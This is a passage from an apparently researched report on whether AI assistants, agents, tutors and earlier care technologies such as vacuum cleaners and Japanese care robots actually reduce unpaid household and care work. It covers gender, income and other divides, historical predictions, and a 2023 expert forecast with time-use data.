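The sociologist Marianne Cooper doubts that assistants will free women's time. In *Can AI Free Women from the Mental Load of Caregiving?* (2026), she draws on Cowan's history of household appliances to argue that technology rarely fixes social problems, because people use it within their existing beliefs and relationships. Constant connection has already left many women feeling that they are never off the clock, and assistants are arriving when mothers feel intense pressure to be perfect parents. The New Yorker's *The A.I. Gender Gap Meets the Parenting Gender Gap* (2026) connects the new tools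 to a related problem, that women so often do the work of anticipating and monitoring.

Some of the Lurie Children's results fit Cooper's argument. More parents said they used AI to make better decisions (23%) than to save time (19%). The 37% who used it to plan activities or crafts may have given themselves more to do, since helping a child build a papier-mâché volcano that a chatbot suggested may take an afternoon.

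With soccer, too, planning takes far less time than the activity itself. Suppose a ten-week season requires 5 hours of planning and 30 hours of driving and watching. An assistant that halves the planning saves the parent 2.5 hours. If easier planning leads the family to sign up for another activity of the same size, that adds 32.5 hours. Across many families, the saving would disappear if one in 13 did this. Families whose week is already full would be less likely to add an activity, and some parents would enjoy the extra games.

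Slaughter and Patel Thompson are more optimistic, arguing that an assistant able to handle a whole task, including its hidden parts, could spare parents constant messages and to-do lists and leave families more time together. Altman and Humberd (2023), two business professors, likewise think that AI and self-driving cars may help narrow the gap between women's and men's household labor. In the soccer example, a self-driving car could do much of the driving, although a young child would still need someone to go along.

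Cooper also reports an estimate by the consulting firm PwC that AI help with unpaid household work could be worth $330 billion if 40% of people adopted it. The figure includes the value of lower stress as well as time savings. It is an estimate of potential gains, so it doesn't show whether families would keep the saved time free or fill it with other tasks.

The two sides disagree mainly about what parents would do with a lighter load, which no study has yet measured. But both could accept a condition that follows from Slaughter and Patel Thompson's own warning, which is that the assistant must reliably run the sports season and not just make each message quicker to handle. Otherwise the parent is still in charge of the season and has more capacity to take on another. If the assistant did run it, the parent could stop thinking about it, which would be a relief even if the family later added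 swimming.

Schools and clubs will also affect the result, as stores and doctors did once most families had cars. In Behavioral Scientist, Daminger suggests that institutions should reduce the planning they demand, for example by sending timely reminders or making school and daycare schedules easier to coordinate. A league that fixed its schedule in advance would spare every family later changes, including families without an assistant. Julia Freeland Fisher, of the Clayton Christensen Institute, made a similar point in Axios' *AI is triaging mothers' hidden labor*, calling most AI a "self-help engine" and saying that offering it to mothers is another way of telling them no social or material support is coming.

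### Agents that act without being asked

The newest assistants offer help without being asked. In 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Pulse to Pro subscribers, presenting it as a proactive personal assistant. Axios' *AI moves into family life* describes a broader move in 2026 from smart speakers that wait for a command to systems that remember conversations, infer a household's patterns and adapt to each member.

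An agent with access to a family's email and calendar could change the anticipating stage most. It could detect that last year's soccer registration closed in July, find this year's form and fill it in before a parent has thought about the sport. It could also check for schedule changes all season. The parent would no longer need to remember to ask, which the researcher in The Persistent had failed to do.

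The best-known example is Jesse Genet, a former startup chief executive in a blended family with seven children. Axios reports that her AI agents shop for groceries, help run the children's homeschooling schedule and handle legal and financial paperwork. Rowlands (2026), in *The Mom Who Runs a Household With a Staff of AI Agents*, recommends a New York magazine profile that introduces the agents by name. Genet's example shows that agents can already take on substantial parts of running a home. But her experience running a company may make managing agents easier, and few parents have that experience.

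Even a perfect AI agent would leave most housework undone. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, wrote when the company launched Pulse that the average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics and errands. But according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average hours per day spent in selected household activities*, food preparation and cleanup, indoor cleaning and laundry made up 61% of the time Americans spent on household activities in 2025, while household management made up 9%. Jane Alexander, who runs a company that is building an AI companion for parents, told Axios she was frustrated that AI can't do the dishes or vacuum.

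Agents also give parents something new to monitor. Suppose an agent handles 40 family messages a week and gets 98% of them right, which means it makes a mistake about every nine days. Reviewing all 40 messages would take a parent 20 minutes a week at 30 seconds each. If the agent instead asks for approval only on the five that involve spending money or changing who picks up a child, the review takes two and a half minutes, but most of the mistakes will probably be among the other 35. A mistake about jersey color may be fine, but the wrong playing field in the calendar could leave a child waiting alone. A parent who keeps the real schedule in mind to catch such mistakes is still doing much of the cognitive labor.

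Families whose needs differ from what designers expect may have to do much more of this work. *Making Smart Homes Fit for Autistic Children* (2026) describes caregivers who repeatedly translated a child's speech for a device, corrected its automation by hand or selected every acceptable interaction. The study calls the family in this role a "compatibility layer" between the child and the product. The researchers argue that evaluations of such systems should count this labor. For a family assistant, that would mean subtracting the time parents spend correcting it from the time it saves.

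## Which households and which family members gain or lose?

An AI assistant can save a household several hours a week and still leave one member with more to do. It can also help some kinds of families far more than others. Researchers have not yet timed care work in different kinds of homes before and after they started using AI, so the evidence comes from surveys of who uses AI, records of who opens parenting apps, and studies of how couples already divide the planning.

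### Managers and helpers

Many couples settle into roles that Daminger calls Manager and Helper. The Manager decides what is worth doing, in what order and to what standard, and the Helper does particular tasks when asked. In different-sex couples, the Manager is usually the woman. A survey of more than 2,000 American parents, cited in The New Yorker, introduced the term "gendered cognitive stickiness" for this tendency.

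Daminger thinks AI could be "the best Helper ever," since it won't ignore the Manager, criticize how she asks or forget an instruction. But she doubts it can be a Manager, partly because she would have to keep updating its rules. She could tell it never to book a meeting before 11 a.m., for example, but she makes exceptions for collaborators abroad, and if the rain stops suddenly she wants to go for a run. She also argues that running a family well depends on deeply understanding the people in it, a form of care she thinks no machine can replicate. She expects AI to remove some of the drudgery of planning but little of the total work.

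Daminger wrote this while still revising *What's on Her Mind*, and assistants have improved since. One with access to three years of a family's calendar may learn some of the exceptions without being told, but someone still has to decide whether the family wants another evening of soccer.

If AI becomes the perfect Helper, it may replace the Helper a family already has. Asking an assistant to compare summer camps is easier than asking a husband who may forget, so a mother might stop asking him. He would have more free time, but she would still have to instruct the assistant and check its work.

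Altman and Humberd (2023), in *The Gendered Division of Household Labor and Emerging Technologies*, describe a case in which AI helped the mother instead. A colleague's husband was at home with their nine-year-old son on a rainy day, and they took ChatGPT's suggestion to bake cookies. They went back to ChatGPT when they lacked some ingredients and again when the cookies baked too slowly. The father never phoned his wife, who finished her workday without interruption. Altman and Humberd call this a second-order effect, meaning an effect on someone in the household other than the tool's user. They concede that a search engine might have done as well, and this is only one family's story. But answering a partner's questions is part of a Manager's job, so a father who stops asking them takes on a little of that work himself.

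The table gives invented figures for a couple in which the mother spends 7 hours a week on planning and errands and the father spends 3, mostly at her request.

| Hours a week | Mother | Father | Total | Mother's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 7 | 3 | 10 | 70% |
| AI replaces 2 hours of the father's help, and the mother spends half an hour managing it | 7.5 | 1 | 8.5 | 88% |
| AI replaces 2 hours of the mother's own tasks, and she spends half an hour managing it | 5.5 | 3 | 8.5 | 65% |
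| The father spends half an hour asking AI, which saves the mother an hour of answering him | 6 | 3.5 | 9.5 | 63% |

The household saves an hour and a half whether AI replaces the father's help or takes over the mother's tasks. But the mother works half an hour more in the first case and an hour and a half less in the second. Hertog and colleagues, quoted by Altman and Humberd, argue that automating tasks women mostly do will benefit women more than men. In this example, that is true only when AI takes over the mother's tasks.

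### Women's and men's use of AI

American women are now almost as likely as men to use chatbots, but men use them more often. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, in which 50% of men and 47% of women said they used chatbots, up from 39% and 28% in 2024. Men were more likely to use chatbots every day (27% against 20%), to feel extremely or very confident with them (22% against 15%) and to say that chatbots help their productivity (35% against 25%). NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) covers AI of any kind in personal life and finds a wider gap, with 67% of men and 58% of women using it at least occasionally in November 2025.

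Pew found that men use chatbots more than women do, but it didn't ask about parenting. Men's heavier use would relieve mothers if fathers were asking about things like rashes and packed lunches. Men's lead was clearest in using chatbots to search for information, for entertainment and for work tasks, and they were barely ahead in seeking medical advice (21% against 19%). Women were slightly more likely to use chatbots for emotional support.

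Most users of tools made for parents seem to be women. In *The Digital Second Shift*, Cai, Dong and Xie (2025) analyzed more than 6,000 records of Chinese app use from 2022 and 2023, each giving the share of an app's users who were female. Women made up nearly two-thirds of parenting app users but less than half of the users of a typical other app. Their share was above 80% in several categories for the early stages of a child's development. The records predate most of today's AI assistants, but they suggest that women would be more likely to set one up for their family. Cooper also cites research, including a study across 29 countries, showing that women often take the lead in their family's online communications. A parent who already receives the school's emails is the obvious person to give an assistant access to them.

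Setting up an assistant takes time that such a parent may not have. The researcher writing in The Persistent thinks this is a big reason women hold back from AI, and says she felt overwhelmed by the options whenever she thought about starting.

### Income, education and free time

AI use rises steeply with income and education. The table combines Pew Research Center's (2026) income figures with NORC's education figures.

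| Share of American adults | Lowest group | Middle group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots, by family income (February 2026) | 41% | 49% | 66% |
| Use AI in personal life, by education (November 2025) | 50% | 60% | 78% |
| Have some or a lot of trust in AI information, by education (November 2025) | 41% | 48% | 61% |

In NORC's surveys, the gap in personal AI use between people with a bachelor's degree and those with no more than a high school education grew from 20 percentage points in April 2025 to 28 in November. The gap between men and women shrank from 12 points to 9 over the same period. The browsing data from home computers also show higher adoption in richer households. The surveys cover all adults, so parents may differ from these averages. YouGov found that 21% of parents of children under 18 had a great deal of trust in AI's accuracy, compared with 8% of other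 Americans.

Price is unlikely to explain most of the income gap, because many chatbots have free versions. Sarah Dooley, founder of AI-Empowered Mom, told Axios that the barriers of cost and technical knowledge for families are "next to nothing." But in a Pew Research Center survey, 29% of non-users said not knowing how to use chatbots was a major reason they didn't use them. More cited lack of interest (60%), worries about personal information (54%) or distrust of the answers (45%). Pew did not offer cost as a reason.

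Free time may matter as much as money. Medill's *Research suggests less busy parents use AI more* is an interview with Lan Nguyen Chaplin, a marketing professor, about a 2025 survey of 416 employed parents. Chaplin and a co-author, Tom van Laer, asked how the parents used AI for education, emotional support and household management, and how they felt about it. Parents with more free time used AI more than busier parents did. According to SBS Dutch, the researchers had not expected parents with busy jobs to avoid it. The headline adds that the less busy parents "may not trust it," but in the interview Chaplin says that the parents who could benefit a lot are often the ones who trust AI least.

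Chaplin and van Laer explain this by dividing trust into three parts. Parents need the mental space to learn a tool and confirm that it works, they need to feel safe letting it play a supporting role at home, and they need to feel in control of it. An overworked parent is likely to lack at least the mental space.

The explanation is plausible, but the interview doesn't include the size of the differences. A single survey also can't rule out that some parents had more free time because they used AI. The survey covers only parents with jobs, although *Women, Work and Caregiving Through the Arc of Family Life* (O’Hanlon, 2026) notes that most American parents with children under 18 have one. Free time might also explain part of the income gap, since a family that pays a cleaner has more time to set up an assistant.

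Richer families may adopt these tools to do more for their children. Cai and colleagues found that parenting apps were more popular, and their users more often female, in Chinese cities where women had more education and income. They found no such pattern for beauty and shopping apps, so familiarity with phones doesn't seem to explain it. They conclude that these mothers chose the apps as part of an intensive style of parenting. The evidence for this is somewhat indirect, because the data break down each app's users by sex and by city, but not by both together.

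### A first tutor or a cheaper substitute

AI could give poorer families help they could not otherwise afford. Coyle (2026), in *Unpaid Work in the AI Age*, expects free AI tools to widen access to services that now require an expensive professional. Even a mediocre AI tutor may help a child who has never had a tutor. Early television similarly seems to have helped most where parents read to their children least. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) gives some support, finding that people in poorer countries used AI more for schooling, while people in richer countries used it more for leisure and work at home. However, the early adopters in poorer countries may have been among the better-off people there.

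Poorer families could also get AI in place of human help. A school short of money might replace its after-school tutors with software, or a public program might replace visits from a family adviser with a chatbot. Richer families would keep their human tutors and nannies and use AI as well. Poorer children would then lose human help, even if the software was good.

The table gives a rough estimate of how a child's gain or loss depends on what AI tutoring replaces. It uses the average gains from Contractor and Reyes, 0.19 standard deviations for AI tutoring and 0.29 for human tutoring, and assumes that a child who has both gets both gains in full.

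| Situation | Poorer child's gain | Richer child's gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the richer family has a human tutor | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| The poorer family gets AI, and the richer family changes nothing | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Both families get AI, and the richer one keeps its tutor | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Both children have human tutors, the poorer one through school | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
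| The school replaces its tutor with AI, and the richer family has both | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

In both cases where the richer child has a human tutor and AI, the poorer child ends up with only the AI tutor and the same 0.19. This is a clear gain for a child who had no tutor before, but a loss of 0.10 for one whose school used to provide a human tutor. The real gaps may be smaller, because the figures come from different trials and the gains from human tutoring and AI probably overlap. If AI tutors become as good as human ones, as they already were in *StudentBench*, a child whose school replaced the human tutor with AI would lose little in test scores but might still miss the tutor.

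To find out which of these is happening, researchers would need to record what each family gave up when it adopted AI. Surveys could compare the hours richer and poorer families spend with human tutors, sitters and relatives before and after adoption. Records from schools and public programs could show whether those that buy AI go on to employ fewer people, and whether this happens mostly in poor districts. The hopeful account would be right if poorer families added AI and kept all their human help. If their hours with people fell while those of richer families held steady, AI would be creating a second tier of care.

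*AI-Assisted Parenting Guidance and Child Development* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial planned in rural China that will assign 78 primary-school classes, with more than 2,500 children, to one of three groups. Parents in one group will get a guidebook adapted from UNICEF guidelines, parents in another will get a chatbot that gives personalized advice, and parents in the third will get neither. The trial can show whether a chatbot helps these families more than a printed guide or no guidance, but not how well it would replace a human adviser, because no group has one.

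### Families with the least spare time

Single-parent households have the most to gain from the help a second adult would provide. Moyano Dávila's *Burnout in the Inbox* describes a single mother with a full-time job who received seven messages from her daughter's school during an important meeting. The school then called because nine-year-old Clara had forgotten her lunch. An AI assistant could have shown the mother only the message that mattered, but it could not have taken the lunch to school. That evening she gave Clara a phone so that Clara could reach her directly, which also gave the mother another device to supervise. Moyano Dávila argues that such messaging can feel like a lifeline to single parents while adding pressure to be always available.

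A single parent already manages family care without a partner's help, so an AI assistant has no partner's work to replace. It is therefore more likely to save planning time for a single parent than for a couple. It won't help much on mornings when one child is sick and another has to get to school.

Parents of disabled children often have more appointments to arrange and more forms to complete, and AI might help most there. Coyle reports that Americans spend the equivalent of six working days a year dealing with government bureaucracy. She also cites the ATLAS study, in which government services and civic obligations featured nearly 20 times more prominently in people's use of AI than in official time-use data. People already seem to be seeking this kind of help, though a long conversation with AI about a form doesn't prove that the form took less time to complete.

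Hands-on support is less certain to save these parents work. The caregivers of autistic children who had to translate a child's speech for a smart device had extra work because of the device. *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (2026), a review of research on AI in family education, includes a study of AI support for autistic children. That study measured whether parents accepted the idea and intended to use it, which doesn't show how many hours they would save.

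Long or irregular working hours make help more valuable but leave less time to set it up. The Straits Times' *Can AI apps be a mum's second brain?* (2026) describes Lisa Green, a medical resident in Kansas City who uses an assistant called Ollie. Her five-year-old couldn't borrow a library book because he hadn't returned his last one. The family hadn't realized that the due day changed each week, according to a printed schedule he had brought home. An app could track that schedule once someone had photographed it. Green's example shows that a busy parent can adopt such a tool, but the Medill survey suggests that many don't. For a nurse on night shifts, the hardest thing to arrange is probably an adult to sleep in the house, and an AI assistant can't fill that role.

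### Grandparents, nannies and tutors

Families also get help from people outside the couple, some of whom may be worse off if AI tools succeed. Human tutors are most at risk, because AI tutors perform nearly as well in trials and cost far less. The trials don't show what happens to tutors' earnings. Demand might hold up for tutors who motivate children or supervise the software, because parents find it hard to leave those jobs to a machine.

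Coyle points out that digital technology has mostly moved activity from paid work to unpaid work. The washing machine had the same effect, because housewives began doing laundry they had paid laundresses to do. A family that replaces a $60-an-hour tutor with a free program supervised by a parent lowers the tutor's income and the country's measured output, though the child may learn just as much. Official growth figures in Britain and the United States rose in the 1970s and 1980s partly because married women moved from unpaid work into jobs. Free AI services could lower growth figures by moving work back to unpaid family members.

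Nannies do mostly physical work, so software is less likely to replace them, but parents may use it to watch them more closely. Altman and Humberd describe a homeowner who hired a dog walker and used a pet camera to check how the walker treated the dog. They present the camera as giving the owner peace of mind. A similar camera pointed at a nanny might reassure parents too, but the nanny would lose privacy.

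Grandparents and friends may lose parents' company more than they lose care work. McCloskey (2026), in *AI is changing motherhood for the worse*, worries that AI will leave mothers more isolated. She asked ChatGPT whether her sons should share a bedroom, and it gave her a precise age range. In the past she would have called her sisters and friends, who would have told her about their own children. One columnist's experience can't show how common this is. Some parents may be glad to stop asking a critical mother-in-law, and others may still call family or friends because the question gives them an excuse to talk.

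AI could also let grandparents do more. A grandmother who can make a child sit down to homework but can't check the mathematics could leave the checking to a program. But she may be less likely than a grandfather to try it. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), an Italian study, estimated that women's odds of using generative AI were 60% lower than men's. The estimated gap in the probability of use was 5 percentage points among people aged 18 to 34 and 17 among those 65 and over.

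### Children's interests

Children don't always gain when their parents save time, and some gain when their parents save none. An AI tutor that explains fractions well helps the child even if the father still spends the whole hour at the table. A toy that comforts a crying child may save the mother 15 minutes, but Chaplin worries that relying on AI to listen to or comfort children could undermine a warmth that only a caregiver can give. Counting only parents' hours would make the toy look more useful than the tutor because it leaves out the effects on the child.

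The youngest children may fare worst. ISIS Malaysia, a research institute, argues that without protection they could benefit least and be exploited most, because their brains are still developing and they depend heavily on adults. They also can't object if an assistant app exposes their personal data, a risk The Straits Times reports. Bad AI advice to parents can harm children too. In the Lurie Children's survey, 31% of parents had followed AI advice over their own instincts, and 30% of those had done so on a question of health. The survey didn't measure whether the advice was better than the parents' instincts.

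Parents may even allow AI that they think is bad for their children. Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits* describes research in which reports of other teenagers' AI use influenced parents, who came to see AI more as socially necessary than as beneficial. The researchers argue that warning parents about the risks may therefore change little, and that schools or groups of families may have to decide together about AI use.

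| Group | Likely gain or loss | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers | Less work if AI takes over their own planning, more if it replaces the father's help | Weak: good data on who uses AI, none on hours |
| Fathers | Probably some time saved, with a few more problems to solve alone | Weak: one family's story and general surveys |
| Richer and better-educated families | First to benefit, but may use the tools to do more | Moderate on use, weak on hours |
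| Poorer families | Gain where AI adds to the help they have, loss where it replaces people | Moderate that they use AI less, none on replacement |
| Parents with long working hours | Much to gain, but slow to adopt | Weak: a survey of 416 parents |
| Single parents | Gain in planning, little change in physical care | Very weak: individual cases |
| Parents of disabled children | Gain with paperwork, possible loss from correcting tools | Very weak: small studies |
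| Grandparents | Fewer requests for advice, more scope to help with schoolwork | Very weak: a personal account and small studies |
| Nannies | Little loss of work, possibly less privacy | Very weak: reasoning from similar cases |
| Human tutors | Loss of some paid work | Moderate that AI can do much of the teaching, none on earnings |
| Children | Gain from extra teaching, loss if AI replaces attention or their own effort | Moderate on learning, weak on attachment and privacy |

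## How have earlier predictions about machines and care turned out?

For more than a century, inventors, companies and governments have predicted that machines would take over housework, teaching or care. Some promised machines that would do the task without the carer, and others promised machines that would help the carer do it. Comparing these predictions with what happened gives some idea of how far to trust similar promises about AI.

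### A vacuum cleaner instead of a maid

General Electric announced in 1918 that a vacuum cleaner was better than a maid because it didn't quit, get drunk or ask for a raise, as Cowan recounts in Invention & Technology. The promise that the machine would replace the maid partly came true. Servants became much scarcer, and by 1926 slightly more than half of the households in Zanesville, Ohio, owned a vacuum cleaner. But someone still had to push it, and in a home that had lost its maid, that was usually the housewife.

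Early vacuum cleaners didn't make cleaning a carpet less tiring. One early home economist strapped a device for measuring energy use to a student's back and found that vacuuming a carpet took more energy than sweeping it with a hard broom. Vacuuming did get the carpet cleaner, and some households later vacuumed every day.

### Film, radio, teaching machines and online courses

Thomas Edison predicted in 1913 that books would soon be obsolete in schools and that film would completely change the school system within ten years. Supporters of radio were more modest. Benjamin Darrow, who founded the Ohio School of the Air, called his 1932 book *Radio: The Assistant Teacher*. In 1945 William Levenson, who ran a radio station for Cleveland's public schools, suggested that portable radios might one day be as common in classrooms as blackboards. Teachers used film and radio, but schools kept using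 books, and portable radios never became standard classroom equipment.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner built teaching machines that presented one small question at a time and immediately showed the student whether the answer was right. In 1958 he predicted that they would not replace teachers but would let each teacher teach more students, in fewer hours and with fewer chores. American public schools instead went from about 27 pupils per teacher in 1955 to about 16 in 2010. Schools did not use the machines to give each teacher more pupils, though that doesn't prove the machines taught badly.

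Sebastian Thrun, a founder of the online course company Udacity, predicted in 2012 that within 50 years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education. That period ends in 2062, but the early results were discouraging. In the first year of free online courses from Harvard and MIT, only about 5% of registrations led to a certificate. Many people had probably signed up out of curiosity. Others may have lacked someone to keep them working, and parents of young children find that part of teaching the hardest to hand over.

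The largest test of teaching by screen came when schools closed during the COVID-19 pandemic. *The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023) notes that many carers in Britain, especially women, had to act as unpaid teaching assistants and IT support on top of their usual duties. Schools had no time to prepare, so a planned program might have required less work from parents. But the technology moved work from paid teachers to families, much as the washing machine had moved it from laundresses to housewives.

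### Care robots in Japan

In 2007 the Japanese government published Innovation 25, a vision of 2025 in which robots would be a normal part of daily life. Its 2015 Robot Strategy set narrower goals for care. The government aimed to raise the share of people who wanted to use robots when providing care from 60% to 80%, and to have robots help with lifting so that fewer care workers hurt their backs. Most regional governments soon offered nursing homes a subsidy, typically half the price of a robot up to 100,000 yen, or about $1,000.

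The researcher James Wright studied how the plan worked in practice and described what he saw to the anthropologist Jason Danely in *Relatives and Robots*. Wright spent three months with the engineers who ran a large national care robot project, then seven months in a care home that tried three robots. Hug lifted people, Paro was a furry robotic seal that kept them company, and Pepper was a humanoid that entertained them.

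The home kept none of the three robots. Its care workers rejected Hug, perhaps more firmly than the other two, although it had seemed certain to be popular because more than 80% of them reported back pain. Many wanted to care with their own hands, and one said Hug moved residents "like a piece of luggage." All three robots also made work, because staff had to move, clean, store and update them. "The care robots themselves required care," Wright wrote in a passage quoted in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*.

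The staff were willing to use technology. They kept their records on iPads, and the home eventually adopted robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job nobody wanted to do. Vogt and Koenig, who visited Japanese care facilities in 2019, similarly argue that information technology saved caregivers time but robotic devices did not.

In a 2017 national survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes, 26% had a robot of some kind (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, *Robots and labor in the service sector*, 2026). The most common type, in 14.9% of the homes, monitored whether a resident had fallen or got out of bed. Robots that helped with lifting were in 7.7% of the homes, and robots for conversation or comfort were in 2.8%. Robots were rarer across elder care as a whole. Wright, quoted by Ross Clennett, says that only 10% of more than 9,000 institutions surveyed in 2019 had introduced one.

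Well-run homes might both buy robots and find it easier to hire, so comparing homes with and without robots could mislead. Eggleston and colleagues instead compared regions that planned to subsidize many robots per nursing home with regions that planned to subsidize few or none. Homes in the more generous regions were more likely to have a robot. If the subsidies affected staffing only through robots, any extra staff in those regions must be due to the robots. By this method, having a robot raised the number of care workers by 28%, nurses by 39% and all staff by about 26%, according to Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* (2026). Homes with robots also had less trouble keeping staff.

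The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The average home had 80 staff, so a 26% increase means about 21 more people, which is a large effect for a machine that is often a bed sensor. In the raw figures, homes with robots had 0.72 care workers per resident and homes without had 0.68, a gap that could easily be chance. All the extra staff were on nonregular contracts, which are often part-time, and the survey didn't record hours, so some homes may have divided similar hours among more people.

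Still, the study gives no sign that robots put care workers out of a job. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025), a separate study that followed nursing homes over time, found that staff with robots shifted their effort to tasks that need a human touch. Homes with robots used fewer physical restraints and had fewer residents with pressure ulcers, but homes with mobility robots, which help residents move around by themselves, had more falls.

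A nursing home that is short of staff can count this as a success, since its residents get better care from workers who stay in their jobs longer. The same result would not reduce the hours a family spends on care. Japan's robots haven't ended the country's shortage of care workers, which official projections put at about 380,000 by 2025 and more recent estimates put at 570,000 by 2040.

The plan has had the least effect on family care. Danely interviewed people in Japan who looked after older relatives without pay, and robots never came up. The most advanced technology he saw was a button for calling an ambulance. Even in institutions, some machines need a person working alongside them. *AI is coming for our aging parents, ready or not* (Gulf Today, 2026) gives an eyewitness account of the robot Pepper leading an exercise class while a human handler beside it did all the same movements.

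### Medicine's unadvertised success

Vaccines and antibiotics were meant to save lives, but Cowan also credits them with ending most long nursing at home. During a cholera epidemic in Oklahoma in 1885, an experienced mother sent her daughter instructions to keep a patient's feet warm with hot bricks, wrap cramped limbs in cloths wrung out of hot water, and get medicine into the patient despite constant vomiting. Even strep throat or an ear infection, which antibiotics now treat in a few days, could require weeks of full-time care.

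The average time saved may look small compared with the relief it brought. Before a measles vaccine arrived in 1963, nearly every American child caught the disease. If nursing each child took four hours a day for two weeks, a mother of three would spend 168 hours on measles, or about 13 minutes a week over 15 years. A diary of one ordinary day would rarely record any of that care, but a mother who couldn't leave the house for those six weeks could lose her job.

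Measles was only one of many such diseases, so medicine must have saved far more than 13 minutes a week. Yet housewives spent more time looking after children and other people in 1965 than in the 1920s. Other kinds of care seem to have taken up at least as much time as medicine had saved by then. However, mothers could plan most of that care, and they feared less often for a child's life.

### The record in one table

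| Date and claim | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1913: film will make schoolbooks obsolete and transform schools in ten years | Replacement | Wrong |
| 1918: a vacuum cleaner is better than a maid | Replacement | Partly right: maids became scarce, but housewives took over much of their work |
| 1945: radios may become as common in classrooms as blackboards | Assistance | Wrong |
| 1958: teaching machines will let teachers teach more students in fewer hours | Assistance | Wrong on numbers: schools hired more teachers per pupil |
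| 2007: robots will be part of daily life in Japan by 2025 | Mostly replacement | Wrong for care, apart from limited uses |
| 2012: only ten institutions will deliver higher education in 50 years | Replacement | Not due until 2062, with little sign of it so far |
| 2015: robots will help Japanese care workers with lifting and spare their backs | Assistance | Mixed: staff stayed longer, but few homes had lifting robots in 2017 |
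| Twentieth century: vaccines and antibiotics will prevent and cure disease | Neither: they remove the need for the task | Right, and they ended most long nursing at home |

Predictions that machines would replace people did badly, and predictions that machines would assist them were not reliably better. Where machines helped workers, as in the nursing homes, those workers mostly kept working. Medicine reduced the work most clearly, by making the task unnecessary.

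The list is too short and too selective to give a success rate. People remember bold predictions that failed and forget products that worked without much fuss, such as ready-made clothes, which probably saved housewives several hours of sewing a week.

### The 2023 expert forecast

Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked experts how much unpaid work machines could take over, and describe the results as the first numerical estimates for such work. They modeled the study on a famous 2013 forecast that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. In that forecast, machine-learning researchers judged whether 70 occupations could be automated, and an algorithm extended their judgments to 632 more. Lehdonvirta and colleagues objected that the forecast treated the opinions of one small group as fact. For their own study, they recruited experts from universities, corporate research and business,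 and sought similar numbers of women and men.

They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and can then change their own. It is meant to let people learn from each other without deferring to whoever is most senior. Between September 2020 and June 2021, the study went through three rounds:

- Ten experts helped to refine the questions and a list of 17 tasks, from cooking to teaching children.
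- All 65 experts, 29 in Britain and 36 in Japan, estimated what percentage of the time people spend on each task could be automated in five and ten years. Those with the highest and lowest answers explained their reasons in writing.
- The experts read the results and the explanations, and 57 of them revised at least some of their answers.

On average, they thought 27% of the time spent on a task could be automated within five years and 39% within ten. The ten-year average was 44% for housework and 28% for care. Grocery shopping had the highest estimate, at 59%, and physical childcare had the lowest, at 21%.

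The experts disagreed widely, with ten-year averages across all the tasks ranging from 9% for the most pessimistic to 72% for the most optimistic. Experts in Britain averaged 42% and those in Japan 36%. Business experts averaged 42%, while people in corporate research, who may know best how hard it is to build a working product, averaged 35%.

Women and men gave similar answers overall because opposite gender gaps in the two countries canceled out. British men were more optimistic than British women, while Japanese men were less optimistic than Japanese women. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that Japanese men saw little demand for household automation because they do so little household work. Working-age men in Japan spend 18% as much time on it as women do, compared with 56% in Britain. This explanation is plausible, but with 65 volunteers divided into four groups, age or type of job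 could also explain the pattern.

### Why "automatable" does not mean "saved"

The experts estimated what technology could do, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues warn against reading the figures as a forecast. Nevertheless, the University of Oxford's press release about the study, *40% of time spent on mundane chores could be automated*, turns the 59% estimate for grocery shopping into a prediction that the time people spend on it "would fall by nearly 60%."

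How much automatable time becomes free time depends on how many parents use the tool, how long they spend checking its work, and how much of the saved time they put back into care. Suppose parents each spend 60 minutes a day on care and 28% of it, about 17 minutes, is automatable. If half of parents use the tool, the average saving is 8.4 minutes. If checking takes up a third of that, 5.6 minutes remain. If parents then spend half of that doing more for their children, they keep an average of 2.8 minutes, less than 5% of the original hour. These shares are invented, but each step can only reduce the saving unless parents decide to do less for their children.

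A simulation built on the forecast includes one of these steps. Nihon University's *Data and Methods* explains that researchers asked 24,727 people in Japan and 11,695 in Britain whether they would consider using automation for each task. They then multiplied the answers by the experts' estimates:

simulated cut in a task = share of time that is automatable × share of people willing to automate it

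If 28% of the time can be automated and half of people are willing to automate it, the time falls by 14%. The researchers made this calculation separately for women and men of each age.

The simulation then compares how much unpaid work each group does with how much it receives. Children and old people receive more than they provide, and middle-aged women provide much of the difference. As the population ages, more people need this work and fewer are available to do it. The researchers first project the shortage with no new automation, then subtract the work that automation saves in the simulation to estimate how much of the shortage machines could fill.

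The simulation is useful for seeing how large the savings could be, but it probably overstates them. People who would consider using a product often never buy it. The simulation also leaves out checking time and assumes that each person will want the same amount of unpaid work as in about 2015. This sets n, the response of wants, to zero in the rule for when tools save time. Another version estimates the effect on employment by assuming that people would spend all the time they save on paid work, but households that adopted ChatGPT seem to have spent at least some of their saved time on leisure.

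### An early check: American diaries in 2022 and 2025

The experts' five-year horizon ended between September 2025 and June 2026. Time diaries from Britain or Japan would be the natural test, but the American survey is a convenient way to compare time use before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The table uses Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2022 and 2025, converted to minutes. The childcare rows cover adults living with children of the ages shown, and the other rows cover everyone aged 15 and over.

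| Minutes a day | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary childcare, child under 6 at home | 128 | 138 | +10 |
| Primary childcare, youngest child 6 to 17 | 49 | 47 | −2 |
| Secondary childcare, child under 13 at home | 315 | 305 | −10 |
| All household activities | 113 | 119 | +6 |
| Food preparation and cleanup | 39 | 43 | +4 |
| Household management | 8 | 10 | +2 |
| Shopping for goods | 19 | 18 | −1 |

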